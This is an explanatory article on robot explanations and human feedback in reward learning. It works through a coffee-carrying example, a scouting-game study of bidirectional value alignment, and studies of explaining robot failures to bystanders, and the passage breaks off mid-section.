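# Robot explanations that help people give useful feedback

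## What a person needs to know to correct a robot

A robot arm can learn from its owner how to carry coffee across a table, past an open laptop. The owner guides the arm through the motion a few times, or watches it work and pushes it when it strays, and the robot's software infers from this what the owner wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The owner concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Afterwards the robot keeps the cup level but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

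The owner can correct this, but first has to know what is wrong. A single pass close to the laptop could mean that the robot ignores the laptop, gives it too little weight, or had no better route that day. These call for different corrections, or none. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Explanations are meant to narrow that gap. Here, an explanation is anything the robot says, shows or does that lets a person understand its past actions, its plan or what it has learned.

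The owner of a robot needs to understand less about it than an engineer would. Huang, Held and colleagues (*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, 2017) wanted passengers to be able to predict a self-driving car, and held that they need only a qualitative grasp of its trade-offs, not the equation. To correct a robot, the owner must also see where its priorities differ from their own. Sanneman and Shah (*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2021) reason that people will teach a robot faster and better if they can see the gaps in its estimate of their priorities. The most useful next lesson depends on the robot's current estimate, and most people may be unable to keep track of that unaided over a long interaction.

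### Features, weights and reward

A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. For their simulated coffee task Merker and colleagues defined four: the hand's distance from the laptop, its distance from a nearby person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. The reward function scores a behaviour by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

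R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Only the ratios between the weights affect the robot's choices, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Given the weights, the robot can compute a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by searching for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse: it starts with a person's behaviour and infers weights that would explain it.

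*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) points out that a simple weighted sum of features can represent a wide range of human wishes, because each feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the situation. But complicated features can make the weights hard for the robot's owner to understand. A person can understand a weight on "distance to the laptop", but usually not a weight on the output of a neural network.

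The term "value function" has two meanings in this literature. Here it means the weights that a person or a robot puts on the goals of a task. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, it means the total reward a policy is expected to collect from a given situation onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. That second quantity is called "expected return" below.

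People do not always choose what they like best, so a robot that took every action as a perfect statement of its owner's wishes would learn nonsense from a slip of the hand. The usual remedy is to model the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

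P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to the person. The number β stands for how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. The robot then applies Bayes' rule: for each candidate set of weights, it multiplies its earlier belief by the probability that someone with those weights would have made the choice it saw.

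Using a single β means assuming that the person attends to every feature equally. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own β. If the owner paid no attention to laptop distance while demonstrating, β for that feature is near zero, and every possible weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore cannot tell an owner who doesn't care about the laptop from one who was busy watching the cup. A feature is underspecified when it matters to the person but the demonstrations gave the robot little evidence about it.

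### Two tables

The same problem exists in the other direction, when the owner tries to infer the robot's weights from its behaviour. In an invented example, two features, spill safety and laptop distance, are each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The robot has learned the weights (0.8, 0.2), and the owner's weights are (0.5, 0.5). Each of two tables offers two paths.

| Table and path | Spill safety | Laptop distance | Reward by the robot's weights | Reward by the owner's weights |
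|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table, path A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| First table, path B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second table, path C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Second table, path D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On the first table the robot takes path A, and the owner is satisfied because they would have taken A too. On the second table the robot takes C, but the owner would have taken D. The owner could not have discovered this disagreement from the first run. If the two weights add up to 1, path A beats path B whenever the weight on spill safety exceeds one third, so the robot's choice of A shows only that its weight is above one third. The owner's own weight of one half also meets that condition. Path C beats path D only when the weight on spill safety exceeds five sevenths, or about 0.71, so the owner could have learned from the robot's choice on the second table that it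 puts more weight on spill safety than they do.

More runs on the first table would not help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for a robot that learns from a person, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If the feature differences between paths in a second environment include a direction that the first environment lacks, then even unlimited, error-free feedback in the first cannot rule out some wrong weights that feedback in the second could. The coffee example meets this condition. Paths A and B differ by 0.2 in spill safety and −0.1 in laptop distance, while C and D differ by 0.2 and −0.5, and neither set of differences is a multiple of the other.

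Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. On an empty motorway, the car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether it is cautious or aggressive. A passenger can tell which it is only when the car has to choose between merging in front of another car and merging behind it.

Different weights are harmless as long as they lead to the same behaviour. Brown and colleagues count a robot as exactly aligned in an environment if its policy earns the highest expected return possible there under the human's reward function. By that definition, the coffee robot is aligned on the first table and misaligned on the second, even though its weights are the same. They also prove that, for a robot that reliably maximises its reward, two constructed test environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. The result is encouraging but of limited use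 at home, because the tester must be able to design the environments and an owner has only the tables in the house.

An explanation can replace the missing table. The robot could name its features and weights, or show what it would do in a situation the owner has not seen. It could explain a run it has finished or describe one it is about to make. In each case, the owner learns about path C before the coffee gets near the laptop.

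### Kinds of feedback, and what makes feedback good

Feedback here means what the person gives the robot. It can be a choice between options, a correction, a demonstration, or an acceptance or rejection, as when robots in a scouting game make proposals to a person. Jeon and colleagues showed that a robot can interpret all of these, and several other kinds of feedback, as choices. For each kind, the designer has to decide which options the person was choosing from and which robot behaviour each option represents.

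A robot can treat each kind of feedback as a choice among options. In a comparison, the person sees two paths and picks one. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. When the person pushes the robot's arm, the options are all possible pushes. The robot works out how each push would have changed the rest of its path, and concludes that the person prefers the path the actual push produced. Switching the robot off is a choice between its planned path and one that stops at that moment. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the unstated options, so the designer may get them wrong, and the robot will then draw the wrong conclusion.

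*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey of the kinds of feedback that experiments collect. The reviewers screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20 publications from 2020 to 2025, all of which tested real people and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Preferences and ratings were the simplest formats, and people usually gave them through a screen. Corrections came as a yes-or-no signal or with a strength attached. Demonstrations needed cameras or force sensors and more processing. The reviewers found no format that researchers prefer everywhere.

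They describe the quality of feedback by its information value, and say that correctness and timing affect it. Feedback is correct if it agrees with what the person really wants, timely if it arrives while the robot can still connect it with the right stretch of behaviour, and informative if it narrows down the weights. Feedback can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, when an owner approves path A on the first table, the feedback is correct and may well be timely, but it does almost nothing to narrow down the weights.

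An honest answer can even do slight harm. Suppose the robot considers only two possible sets of weights for its owner, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), and thinks them equally likely, with β set at 10. An owner with equal weights would pick A over B with a probability of 62 per cent, and an owner with weights of (0.8, 0.2) would do so with a probability of 80 per cent. So if the owner's weights are in fact equal and they pick A, the robot's belief in the correct weights falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If they instead pick D over C on the second table, that belief rises to 70 per cent. Both answers are honest, and an owner who doesn't know what the robot believes has no reason to think that one matters more than the other.

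The kind of feedback matters as well. Larian and colleagues compared four kinds in a small grid world with a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because one demonstration implies that the path shown is at least as good as every alternative. Comparisons came next, then corrections, then emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons overtook demonstrations because a comparison can set any two paths against each other. The order also depends on the task. In a second grid world, which contained lava, emergency stops did better than randomly chosen comparisons because the stops clustered just before the robot stepped into the lava, while most random pairs of paths did not differ in lava contact. Real people tire and make mistakes, so these rankings show the most each kind of feedback could convey.

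Coroiu and colleagues studied the timing of feedback with 44 people, who sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot fetched and carried. Participants gave a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could open the rating panel whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The prompted group gave more ratings, 9.2 on average against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload. But 93 per cent of their ratings were positive, against 78 per cent in the unprompted group. The unprompted ratings also agreed much better with how safe people said afterwards they had felt.

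The experiment has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The prompt came just as a delivery was completed, which may have made people more approving, and an automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense. The participants came from the researchers' own institute. The study also measured how well the ratings reflected people's feelings, but did not show that a robot learns better from them. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely only on the quantity of feedback, which is what the field mostly records. Of the 20 reviewed publications, eight counted pieces of feedback, two assessed whether the feedback was correct, and one assessed its timing.

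### Four things a study can measure

A claim that an explanation "worked" may be based on any of four measurements, and a good result on one does not guarantee good results on the others.

Habibian and colleagues give two common measures of how well a robot knows a person's values. Error is the squared distance between the robot's weights and the right ones, which for the coffee robot is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Regret is the reward that the person loses because the robot acts on its own weights. Regret is zero on the first table and 0.15 on the second (0.70 for D minus 0.55 for C), although the error is 0.18 on both. Low regret in a single environment may therefore mean only that the robot's wrong weights do little harm there.

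It is harder to establish how well the person knows the robot's estimate, because nobody can observe a person's mental model (what they believe about how the robot works, what it knows and what it will do). In many experiments, researchers ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". An owner who has watched only the first table might sincerely but wrongly agree. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests that can detect this mistake. The person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses which of several paths the robot would rate highest, or demonstrates the path they think it would rate highest.

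The tests can give different results. On the first, an owner who named both coffee features but ranked neither above the other would score two out of three. The last test scores a person's demonstration by its reward under the robot's weights, as a share of the highest possible reward. An owner who wrongly expected the robot to take path D would score 0.70/0.76, or 92 per cent, despite missing the most important thing to know.

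Researchers often infer the quality of feedback from how much the robot improves, but this mixes the person's contribution with that of the learning algorithm. With a poor algorithm, a robot may learn little from an excellent correction. Better understanding also may not produce better feedback. Sanneman and Shah note that people who grasp all the features and weights may still be unable to turn them into a plan, and an owner who knows that the robot gives the laptop too little weight still has to work out where to push the arm. Conversely, an owner who has no idea what the robot's current weights are might give a very good demonstration if the robot asked for one with the laptop in mind.

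The fourth is trust, the person's confidence that the robot will behave reliably. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behavior, such as how often a person intervenes. Habibian and colleagues found that communication generally raised trust or something close to it, but they did not claim an increase under any one definition because the studies measured it so differently. In the review by Coroiu and colleagues, only one of the 20 publications measured trust, and one other measured perceived safety. More trust is not always better. An owner who trusts the robot because of how it behaved at the first table has less reason to watch it at the second, where it will take the cup along path C.

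## A scouting game in which robots propose, explain and learn

In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) had students play a game in which simulated robots propose plans and learn the player's priorities from the answers. Some players saw only the proposals, while others also got a short or long explanation of each. Throughout each game, the researchers tracked how accurately the robots estimated the player's priorities and how accurately the player estimated the robots' priorities. The results can therefore show whether an explanation that helps a person understand a robot also helps the robot learn from that person.

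The player commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. Each tile's contents, which may include a device, stay hidden until a scout comes close. On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating loops of wired devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks. These goals conflict. For example, a scout that detours to collect gold arrives later.

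The value function determines how the scouts should trade off these goals. It assigns each of the four goals a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. The player can read it on the screen, but the scouts have no access to it. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven value functions and gave each player one at random. Four had a single dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. Gao's dissertation, *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (2022), also reports the study and defines the team's overall score as a reward function like the coffee robot's, with the four goals as features and the player's percentages as weights.

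This arrangement resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe this as a setting where a person and a robot share a reward function that the robot has to learn while they work. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers often model value alignment as a game of this kind. The scouts have no recorded demonstrations to start from and must learn during the mission from a few yes-or-no answers.

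### One round

At the start of a round, the software updates its picture of the map from what the scouts have detected, then compares plans for the team. For each plan, it simulates the rest of the game several times, with different guesses about the hidden tiles, and averages the results on the four goals. These averages are the plan's features, and the software selects the plan with the highest reward under its current weights. It cannot check every possible plan, so it uses rules of thumb to build a smaller set to search.

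Each scout then proposes its own part of the plan, and the player accepts or rejects each of the three proposals. After the software updates its weights, a scout whose proposal was accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows, while a scout whose proposal was rejected makes a new plan with the updated weights and sets off without asking again. Yuan and colleagues don't let the player reject the new plan because a player who could keep rejecting plans until the right path came up would in effect be driving the scouts by remote control.

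Judging a proposal is hard. The researchers estimate that the scouts' planning problem has a game tree of about 10¹²⁶ possible courses, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. A coloured line on the map shows a player where the scout would go, but it is much harder to see what the team would gain from that route or what the scout would do otherwise.

### Learning from a yes or a no

The scouts' learning rule has two parts, which Yuan and colleagues call levels of theory of mind. Mao and colleagues define theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to others. At level 1, the scouts attribute only preferences to the player. They assume that the better a proposal serves the goals the player values, the more likely the player is to accept it.

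To apply this, the software needs to know what the player is choosing between. It takes the candidate team plans that include the proposed path and totals their features, which gives f₊. It does the same for the plans that leave the path out, which gives f₋. Writing w·f for the weighted sum of the features, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = exp(β₁ w·f₊) / (exp(β₁ w·f₊) + exp(β₁ w·f₋))

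This is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule with two options, and β₁ again stands for how reliably the player picks the better one. The software treats the three proposals as separate choices, so it multiplies three such terms to get the probability of a whole answer.

After the player has answered, the software shifts the weights in the direction that would have made the answer more probable:

new w = w + η·g, where g = β₁ (f of the option chosen − f expected)

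The option chosen is f₊ after an acceptance and f₋ after a rejection. The expected value is the average of the two, weighted by the probability the software gave each answer. With three proposals, g is the sum of three differences between the option chosen and the expected value, one for each proposal. The step size η sets how far one answer can move the weights. If the step makes any weight negative or the weights no longer add up to 1, the software moves them back to allowed values.

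Suppose a scout proposes a fast path that passes by a suspicious loop of devices. The scouts always start with equal weights of 0.25. Let β₁ be 1 and the step size be 0.5, and let the features, scaled between 0 and 1, have the following values.

| Goal | Starting weight | Feature with the proposal | Feature without it | Change after rejection | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
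| Investigating devices | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| Exploring tiles | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Collecting gold | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, both options have a reward of 0.4, so the software gives acceptance a probability of 0.5. The player rejects the proposal. The chosen option has a feature value of 0.4 for saving time, which is 0.2 below the expected value of 0.6. The software changes the weight by half that difference, so the weight on saving time falls by 0.1 to 0.15. The weight on investigating devices rises by 0.1. The weights on exploring and collecting gold don't change, because the team would explore as much and collect as much gold either way.

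The calculation also shows how an honest answer can mislead the scouts. A player whose value function puts most of its weight on gold may reject a proposed path because it collects little gold, unaware that the alternatives collect just as little. As before, the software moves weight from time to devices, which this player may not care about. This reverses the problem of unstated options that Jeon and colleagues described, because here the player, not the software, lacks information about the options. If an explanation tells the player what the path is good for compared with other paths, the player's answer is more likely to reflect the comparison used in the software's calculation.

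### Learning from the answers the player did not give

The level-2 rule assumes that the player is also trying to teach. Yuan and colleagues compare this to everyday speech. Someone who says they like warm coffee implies they do not like it hot, since otherwise they would have said "hot". Similarly, a player who wants the scouts to learn will pick whichever of the eight possible answers brings the scouts' weights closest to the true ones. The scouts can therefore learn something from the seven answers the player passed over.

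The software first calculates the level-1 step g(m) for every possible answer m. If w* stands for the player's true weights, it models the probability that the player gives answer m as

q(m) = exp(−β₂ ‖w + η·g(m) − w*‖²) / Σ exp(−β₂ ‖w + η·g(m′) − w*‖²)

The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, which is the measure that Habibian and colleagues call error. An answer that would leave a small error is probable, and one that would leave a large error is improbable. The number β₂ sets how strongly the player favours the better lesson. From this formula the researchers derive the full update:

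new w = w + η·g(m) + 2β₂η² (g(m) − average of g over all answers, weighted by q)

The first two terms are the level-1 update. The last term takes the difference between the step from the answer received and the average step that a teaching player's answers would produce, and moves the weights further in that direction. The formula for q depends on the true weights, which the software is still estimating, so the software uses the result of the level-1 update instead.

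In the example with one proposal and a rejection, the stand-in for the true weights is (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25). An acceptance would have led to (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25), which is a squared distance of 0.08 away. With β₂ at 1, the rejection has a probability of 0.52 under the model and the acceptance 0.48. The last term then moves another 0.096 from time to devices, which almost doubles the effect of the rejection and leaves the weights at about (0.054, 0.446, 0.25, 0.25).

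With a single proposal the extra term can only lengthen the step, but with three it can also change the direction, because it weighs the answers differently. At level 1, the scouts learn little from an answer they expected. If they had thought an acceptance 90 per cent likely in an otherwise identical example, it would raise the weight on time by only 0.02. The level-2 term would still add 0.096, because it treats the acceptance as a lesson that the player chose to give. That speeds up learning if the player was teaching, but the scouts learn too much if the player just let a tolerable plan through. Coroiu and colleagues found that people approve very readily when a robot prompts them for a rating, and the scouts prompt the player for every answer.

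The formula for q also contains the scouts' current weights and their level-1 learning rule, which assumes that the player knows both. This is a strong assumption about someone who has watched three scouts cross a map. Mao and colleagues object more generally that models that infer what people think by assuming rational choice do not properly account for limits on people's information, reasoning and time. Explanations may help the scouts partly by making the assumption about the player's knowledge less wrong, since a player who knows the current weights can better choose an instructive answer. The experiment could not test this idea or show how much the level-2 term contributes, because all three groups played with the same learning rule.

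### What the scouts propose and how they explain it

The scouts propose whatever plan is best by their current weights, although the system would learn faster by proposing the plan whose acceptance or rejection would be most informative. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the most informative proposal is usually one that the scouts are very unsure about, and a player who keeps seeing such proposals may conclude that the system is unreliable and get a false idea of its priorities. When proposals follow the current weights, the player can see when the scouts have the wrong priorities and reject the plans, for example if all three proposals ignore suspicious devices on a mission that is mainly about bombs.

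This choice can slow learning. The best plan under the scouts' weights may also be the best under the player's, as with path A on the first coffee table, and then the player's approval hardly narrows down the weights. The researchers accepted this so that the proposals would accurately reflect the scouts' current priorities.

Players received different amounts of information about each proposal depending on their experimental group. In the proposal-only group, the player saw the path on the map with a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." This group still received a minimal explanation, since the player could learn what the scout planned to do. In the brief-explanation group, the sentence continued with the path's main advantage: "which is in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". In the full-explanation group, a separate panel added the plan's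 drawbacks, for example that the scout "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection". The full explanations also described how the scouts' weights were changing.

The software builds these sentences by filling in templates. Each template has labels for its properties, such as whether it contains a counterfactual (an account of what would happen otherwise) or mentions a target. After every round the player rates how satisfying the latest proposals and explanations were, and the software uses the rating to choose the next template. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that changes from step to step and cannot be observed directly, in this case the player's current taste in explanations.

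One label marks shortened versions of messages that the player has already seen. The researchers took the idea from studies of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee raises its arm before playfully hitting another, and once the two have interacted often enough, the raised arm alone works as an invitation to play. Similarly, the scouts can leave out the parts of an explanation that the player has seen several times and draw attention to what is new.

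*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a more explicit version of this kind of adaptation for dialogue systems. Its software models the listener, updates the model from the listener's feedback by Bayesian inference, and recalculates the best way to explain as the model changes. The scouts' explainer uses a single satisfaction score. Players were supposed to rate how much an explanation helped them understand the game and guide the robots, but a player may like an explanation because it is short or reassuring. The procedure does not reward a template for leading to a more informative answer.

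### The players and the measurements

The players were students at the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses, who played in a web browser for course credit. After an introduction, they had to pass a test on the rules within two attempts. Of the 167 who passed, Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and then 13 more as outliers, which left 135 players, 45 in each group.

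The outlier rule deserves some caution because it selected players partly by the outcome the researchers wanted to compare. They dropped anyone whose alignment results, at any stage of the game, fell outside the middle half of the distribution by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. This removed four players from the proposal-only group, two from the brief-explanation group and seven from the full-explanation group. The rule probably made the results within each group look more uniform than they were, but 13 exclusions out of 148 are unlikely to account for the large differences between groups.

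Every second proposal, the players used sliders to estimate the scouts' current weights. This directly tests what the player knows and is similar to the weighting task that Sanneman and Shah proposed. The scouts' software did not use the answers. A separate experiment in Gao's dissertation shows why such a test is useful. In it, 202 online participants watched simulated robots move and then judged which positions the robots could reach. Their accuracy correlated only weakly with how easy they said the judgments were (r = 0.109).

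To compare two sets of weights, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by each set and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Four goals make six pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same goal of the two first, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0 on average. A score of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of the pairs are in the right order, 0.4 means 70 per cent and 0.5 means 75 per cent.

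Tau depends on the order of the weights, not their size, so a high tau does not guarantee low regret. If the player's weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, scouts with weights of 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent would score a perfect 1, but could still pass up too many bombs to save a few minutes. Two of the seven value functions make two goals equally important. Under the usual correction for ties, scouts that rank one of those goals slightly higher cannot score 1, even if they have everything else right.

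### What the explanations improved

The scouts learned something in every group, but more with explanations. Their weights reached a tau of about 0.2 against the player's in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the brief-explanation group and 0.5 in the full-explanation group. The differences between groups appeared by a quarter of the way through the game and lasted to the end (p < 0.001 at each of the four points tested). The researchers found no difference between brief and full explanations. Since the software was identical in all groups, explaining what a plan was good for must have helped the scouts learn by changing which plans players accepted and rejected.

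The players' knowledge of the scouts, by contrast, improved only in the two groups that received explanations. The proposal-only group showed no significant improvement between the start and the end of the game (p = 0.776), although these players watched about 15 rounds of proposals and movements. From the halfway point onwards, the players with full explanations estimated the scouts' weights better than either of the other groups. Those with brief explanations did better than the proposal-only group only at the end.

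Games took longer with full explanations, averaging 32.3 minutes, compared with 22.5 minutes with brief explanations and 20.8 minutes with proposals only, although the number of rounds was nearly the same (16.2, 16.4 and 15.4). Each round took about 37 seconds longer with full explanations than with brief ones. Full explanations helped players understand the scouts' weights better, but the scouts' estimates of the player's weights improved little or not at all.

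Trust did not differ detectably between the groups. Every five rounds, the players reported how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to do harm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better alignment may not be enough to make robots seem socially intelligent in a short game. They also suggest that players had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The study therefore provides little evidence about trust in a robot that can fail.

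The evidence that full explanations improved understanding but not feedback is weaker than it may look. Players given full explanations knew more than those given brief ones at the three later points of the game, with p-values of 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031, but none of these falls below 0.017, the threshold under a strict correction for three comparisons. For feedback, the scouts' average tau was higher with full explanations than with brief ones, at 0.5 against 0.4. With 45 players in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a modest real one.

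Players could also score on the knowledge measure without paying attention to the scouts, by setting the sliders to the value function in the panel. Because tau is the same in both directions, their score would then equal the scouts' own, which was about 0.2 in the proposal-only group and 0.4 or 0.5 with explanations. Such copying could account for part of the gap in knowledge between players with and without explanations. It matters less for the comparison between brief and full explanations, where the scouts' scores differed by only 0.1.

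The timing of the effects also suggests that players did not have to know the scouts' weights to give better answers. After a quarter of the game, scouts that gave either kind of explanation had already learned more than scouts that gave none, but the researchers reported a difference in the players' knowledge of the weights only from the halfway point. The early measurements are rough, though, because players had answered the slider question perhaps twice by the first quarter.

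The content of the explanations plausibly explains this. A brief explanation describes the plan. From it, a player whose mission is to find bombs can learn that the path is mainly good for saving time, and can reject it without knowing whether the scouts put 30 or 60 per cent of the weight on time. A full explanation adds the trade-offs and the changes in the weights, which a player needs to know to use the sliders.

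### Why longer explanations did not teach the scouts more

Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Players may have been too busy with the map and messages from three scouts to use the extra detail to improve their answers. Or the answers may have been too coarse. With only eight possible responses in a round, players can often find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts, so the extra information may not improve their answer.

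The players did absorb the detail, since they used it to estimate the scouts' weights, and the explanation based on attention has to account for that. They may still have lacked the time or energy to apply the detail to three proposals at once.

The coarseness of the players' answers seems the more convincing reason. In the example of the fast path past the suspicious devices, suppose two players have a value function that is mostly about bombs. One knows only that the path saves time, while the other knows that the scouts put 25 per cent on bombs when they should put 70. Both press the same button, so the scouts adjust their weights in the same way. If the second player could have said "much more weight on bombs", or drawn a path through the loop of devices, the scouts might have learned what that player knew. An experiment with the same explanations and richer feedback would test this directly,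 and one with a single scout would test whether attention was the reason.

The learning rule may also have limited how much the scouts improved. Their scores levelled off after a quarter of the game, when the players still had about 12 rounds of answers to give. If the scouts' ranking stopped improving while the answers kept coming, better-informed answers might not have helped much either. The step size, the uninformative plans that the scouts rated best and the limit that ties put on tau could all have contributed to the levelling off, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the quality of the players' feedback.

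Gao's experiment on reach suggests that understanding and performance can be only loosely connected, even when people do more than press a button. Participants judged what a robot could reach and then cleared a table with it, doing best if they picked up the objects it could not reach. Teams did better when participants had judged the robot's reach more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.203.

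### What the game leaves open

The full explanation added a separate panel to the brief one, giving the plan's benefits, its drawbacks and the changes in the scouts' weights. The experiment cannot show which of these additions improved the players' knowledge. If it was the changes in the weights, a small chart might work as well and take less than 37 seconds. Players may also have learned more simply because they spent ten more minutes with the game. The question of what people need to know before they can act also arises when a robot has to explain a failure.

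The players also did not have to work out what they wanted, because the screen showed the value function in percentages. The owner of a coffee robot has no such display, and may be unsure how much the laptop matters or think of it only when the cup passes too close. Yuan and colleagues meant the game to mimic missions in which the person's goals are too varied to program in advance. It reproduces the robots' lack of information about those goals, but leaves out the person's own uncertainty. Real owners would probably answer less consistently than the students did, and an explanation that mentions a goal might then change what they want as well as what they know.

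The game computed an overall score from the player's weights, but the researchers left it to later work to determine whether better-aligned scouts also did a better job. A tau of 0.5 might raise the score a lot on a map where the four goals conflict, and barely at all where one path is best for all of them. The researchers also planned to let people ask the robots counterfactual questions, in the hope of increasing trust. Their data and code are public, so others could check how much the results depend on the outlier rule and on players who copied their own value function into the sliders.

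## Explaining a failure so that a bystander can put it right

Unlike the scouts in the game, which kept moving whatever the player answered, a household robot may stop halfway through a job. The person nearest to it, who has probably never studied robotics, then has to get it going again. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied what that person needs to hear. They tested separately whether people could identify what had gone wrong and whether they could choose the right remedy, which is a simple kind of feedback. The results therefore show whether people who understand a failure can also help correct it.

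The simulated robot was a Fetch, a wheeled machine with one arm, which had to move an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail in three ways, each with two possible causes. It might not recognise the object because the object was hidden or missing. Its arm might not reach the object because the object was too far away or too close to other things. It might not get to the table because it had lost track of its position or its motors were malfunctioning. Each of the six causes had one remedy, which only a person could carry out.

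### Five versions of the same failure

Das and colleagues divided people into five groups. One group got no explanation. The others got sentences that combined up to three kinds of information: the action that failed, the context that caused the failure, and the history, meaning the last step that the robot had completed. Slightly reworded, these were the sentences for a hidden object:

| Group | Explanation |
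|---|---|
| No explanation | (none) |
| Action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the one it wanted. |
| Action, context and history | The robot finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the one it wanted, because that object is hidden from view. |

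The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded ten who answered everything correctly before hearing any explanation, assuming these were not novices. That left 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group. Everyone watched three successful runs, then six failures without explanations, then 12 more failures with their group's kind of explanation. After each failure, they named the cause and a remedy.

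The outcome was each person's improvement between the two sets of failures. Das and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision for the answer "hidden object" is the share of a person's "hidden object" answers that were right, and recall is the share of hidden objects that the person identified. Someone who gave this answer every time would have perfect recall but poor precision.

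People who heard the cause improved more at diagnosis than people who got no explanation (p = 0.0012) and people who heard only about actions (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing remedies than the group without explanations (p = 0.007), but the researchers reported no significant advantage over the group that heard only about actions. The remedy test is more informative than the diagnosis test, because hearing the cause gave people the answer to the diagnosis test.

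The evidence for including history is weaker. People whose explanations included history did better on both tests than the group without explanations (p = 0.003 and p = 0.006), but half of the people given history also heard the cause. Das and colleagues recommend including both context and history, although they reported no significant difference between explanations with and without history.

An earlier experiment provides better evidence that people need the cause to choose a remedy. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed 45 people 12 failures each and gave them either no explanation, the failed action only, or the action and its cause. Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action, but those told the cause chose significantly more correct remedies than those told only the action. This makes sense, because someone who knows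 only that the robot could not find the milk still has to decide whether to fetch a carton or move whatever is hiding the milk.

Both kinds of explanation also made people more confident that they had identified the failed action, with no significant difference between the two. Measuring this confidence alone would not have shown the advantage of hearing the cause.

The benefit also depends on what people can see for themselves. In the 2021 study, the fullest explanations improved diagnosis (p = 0.0018) and the choice of remedy (p = 0.044) when the fault was inside the robot, as with a motor problem. When the cause was visible in the scene, they improved diagnosis (p = 0.027), but no kind of explanation significantly improved the choice of remedy. Here, as in the scouting game, people understood more without clearly giving better feedback, although with groups this small, the study could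 easily have missed a real improvement.

### Turning the robot's state into a sentence

The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, knowing the cause of each failure. A robot at home has to produce its own, so Das and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network condenses the input, and the second turns the result into a sentence.

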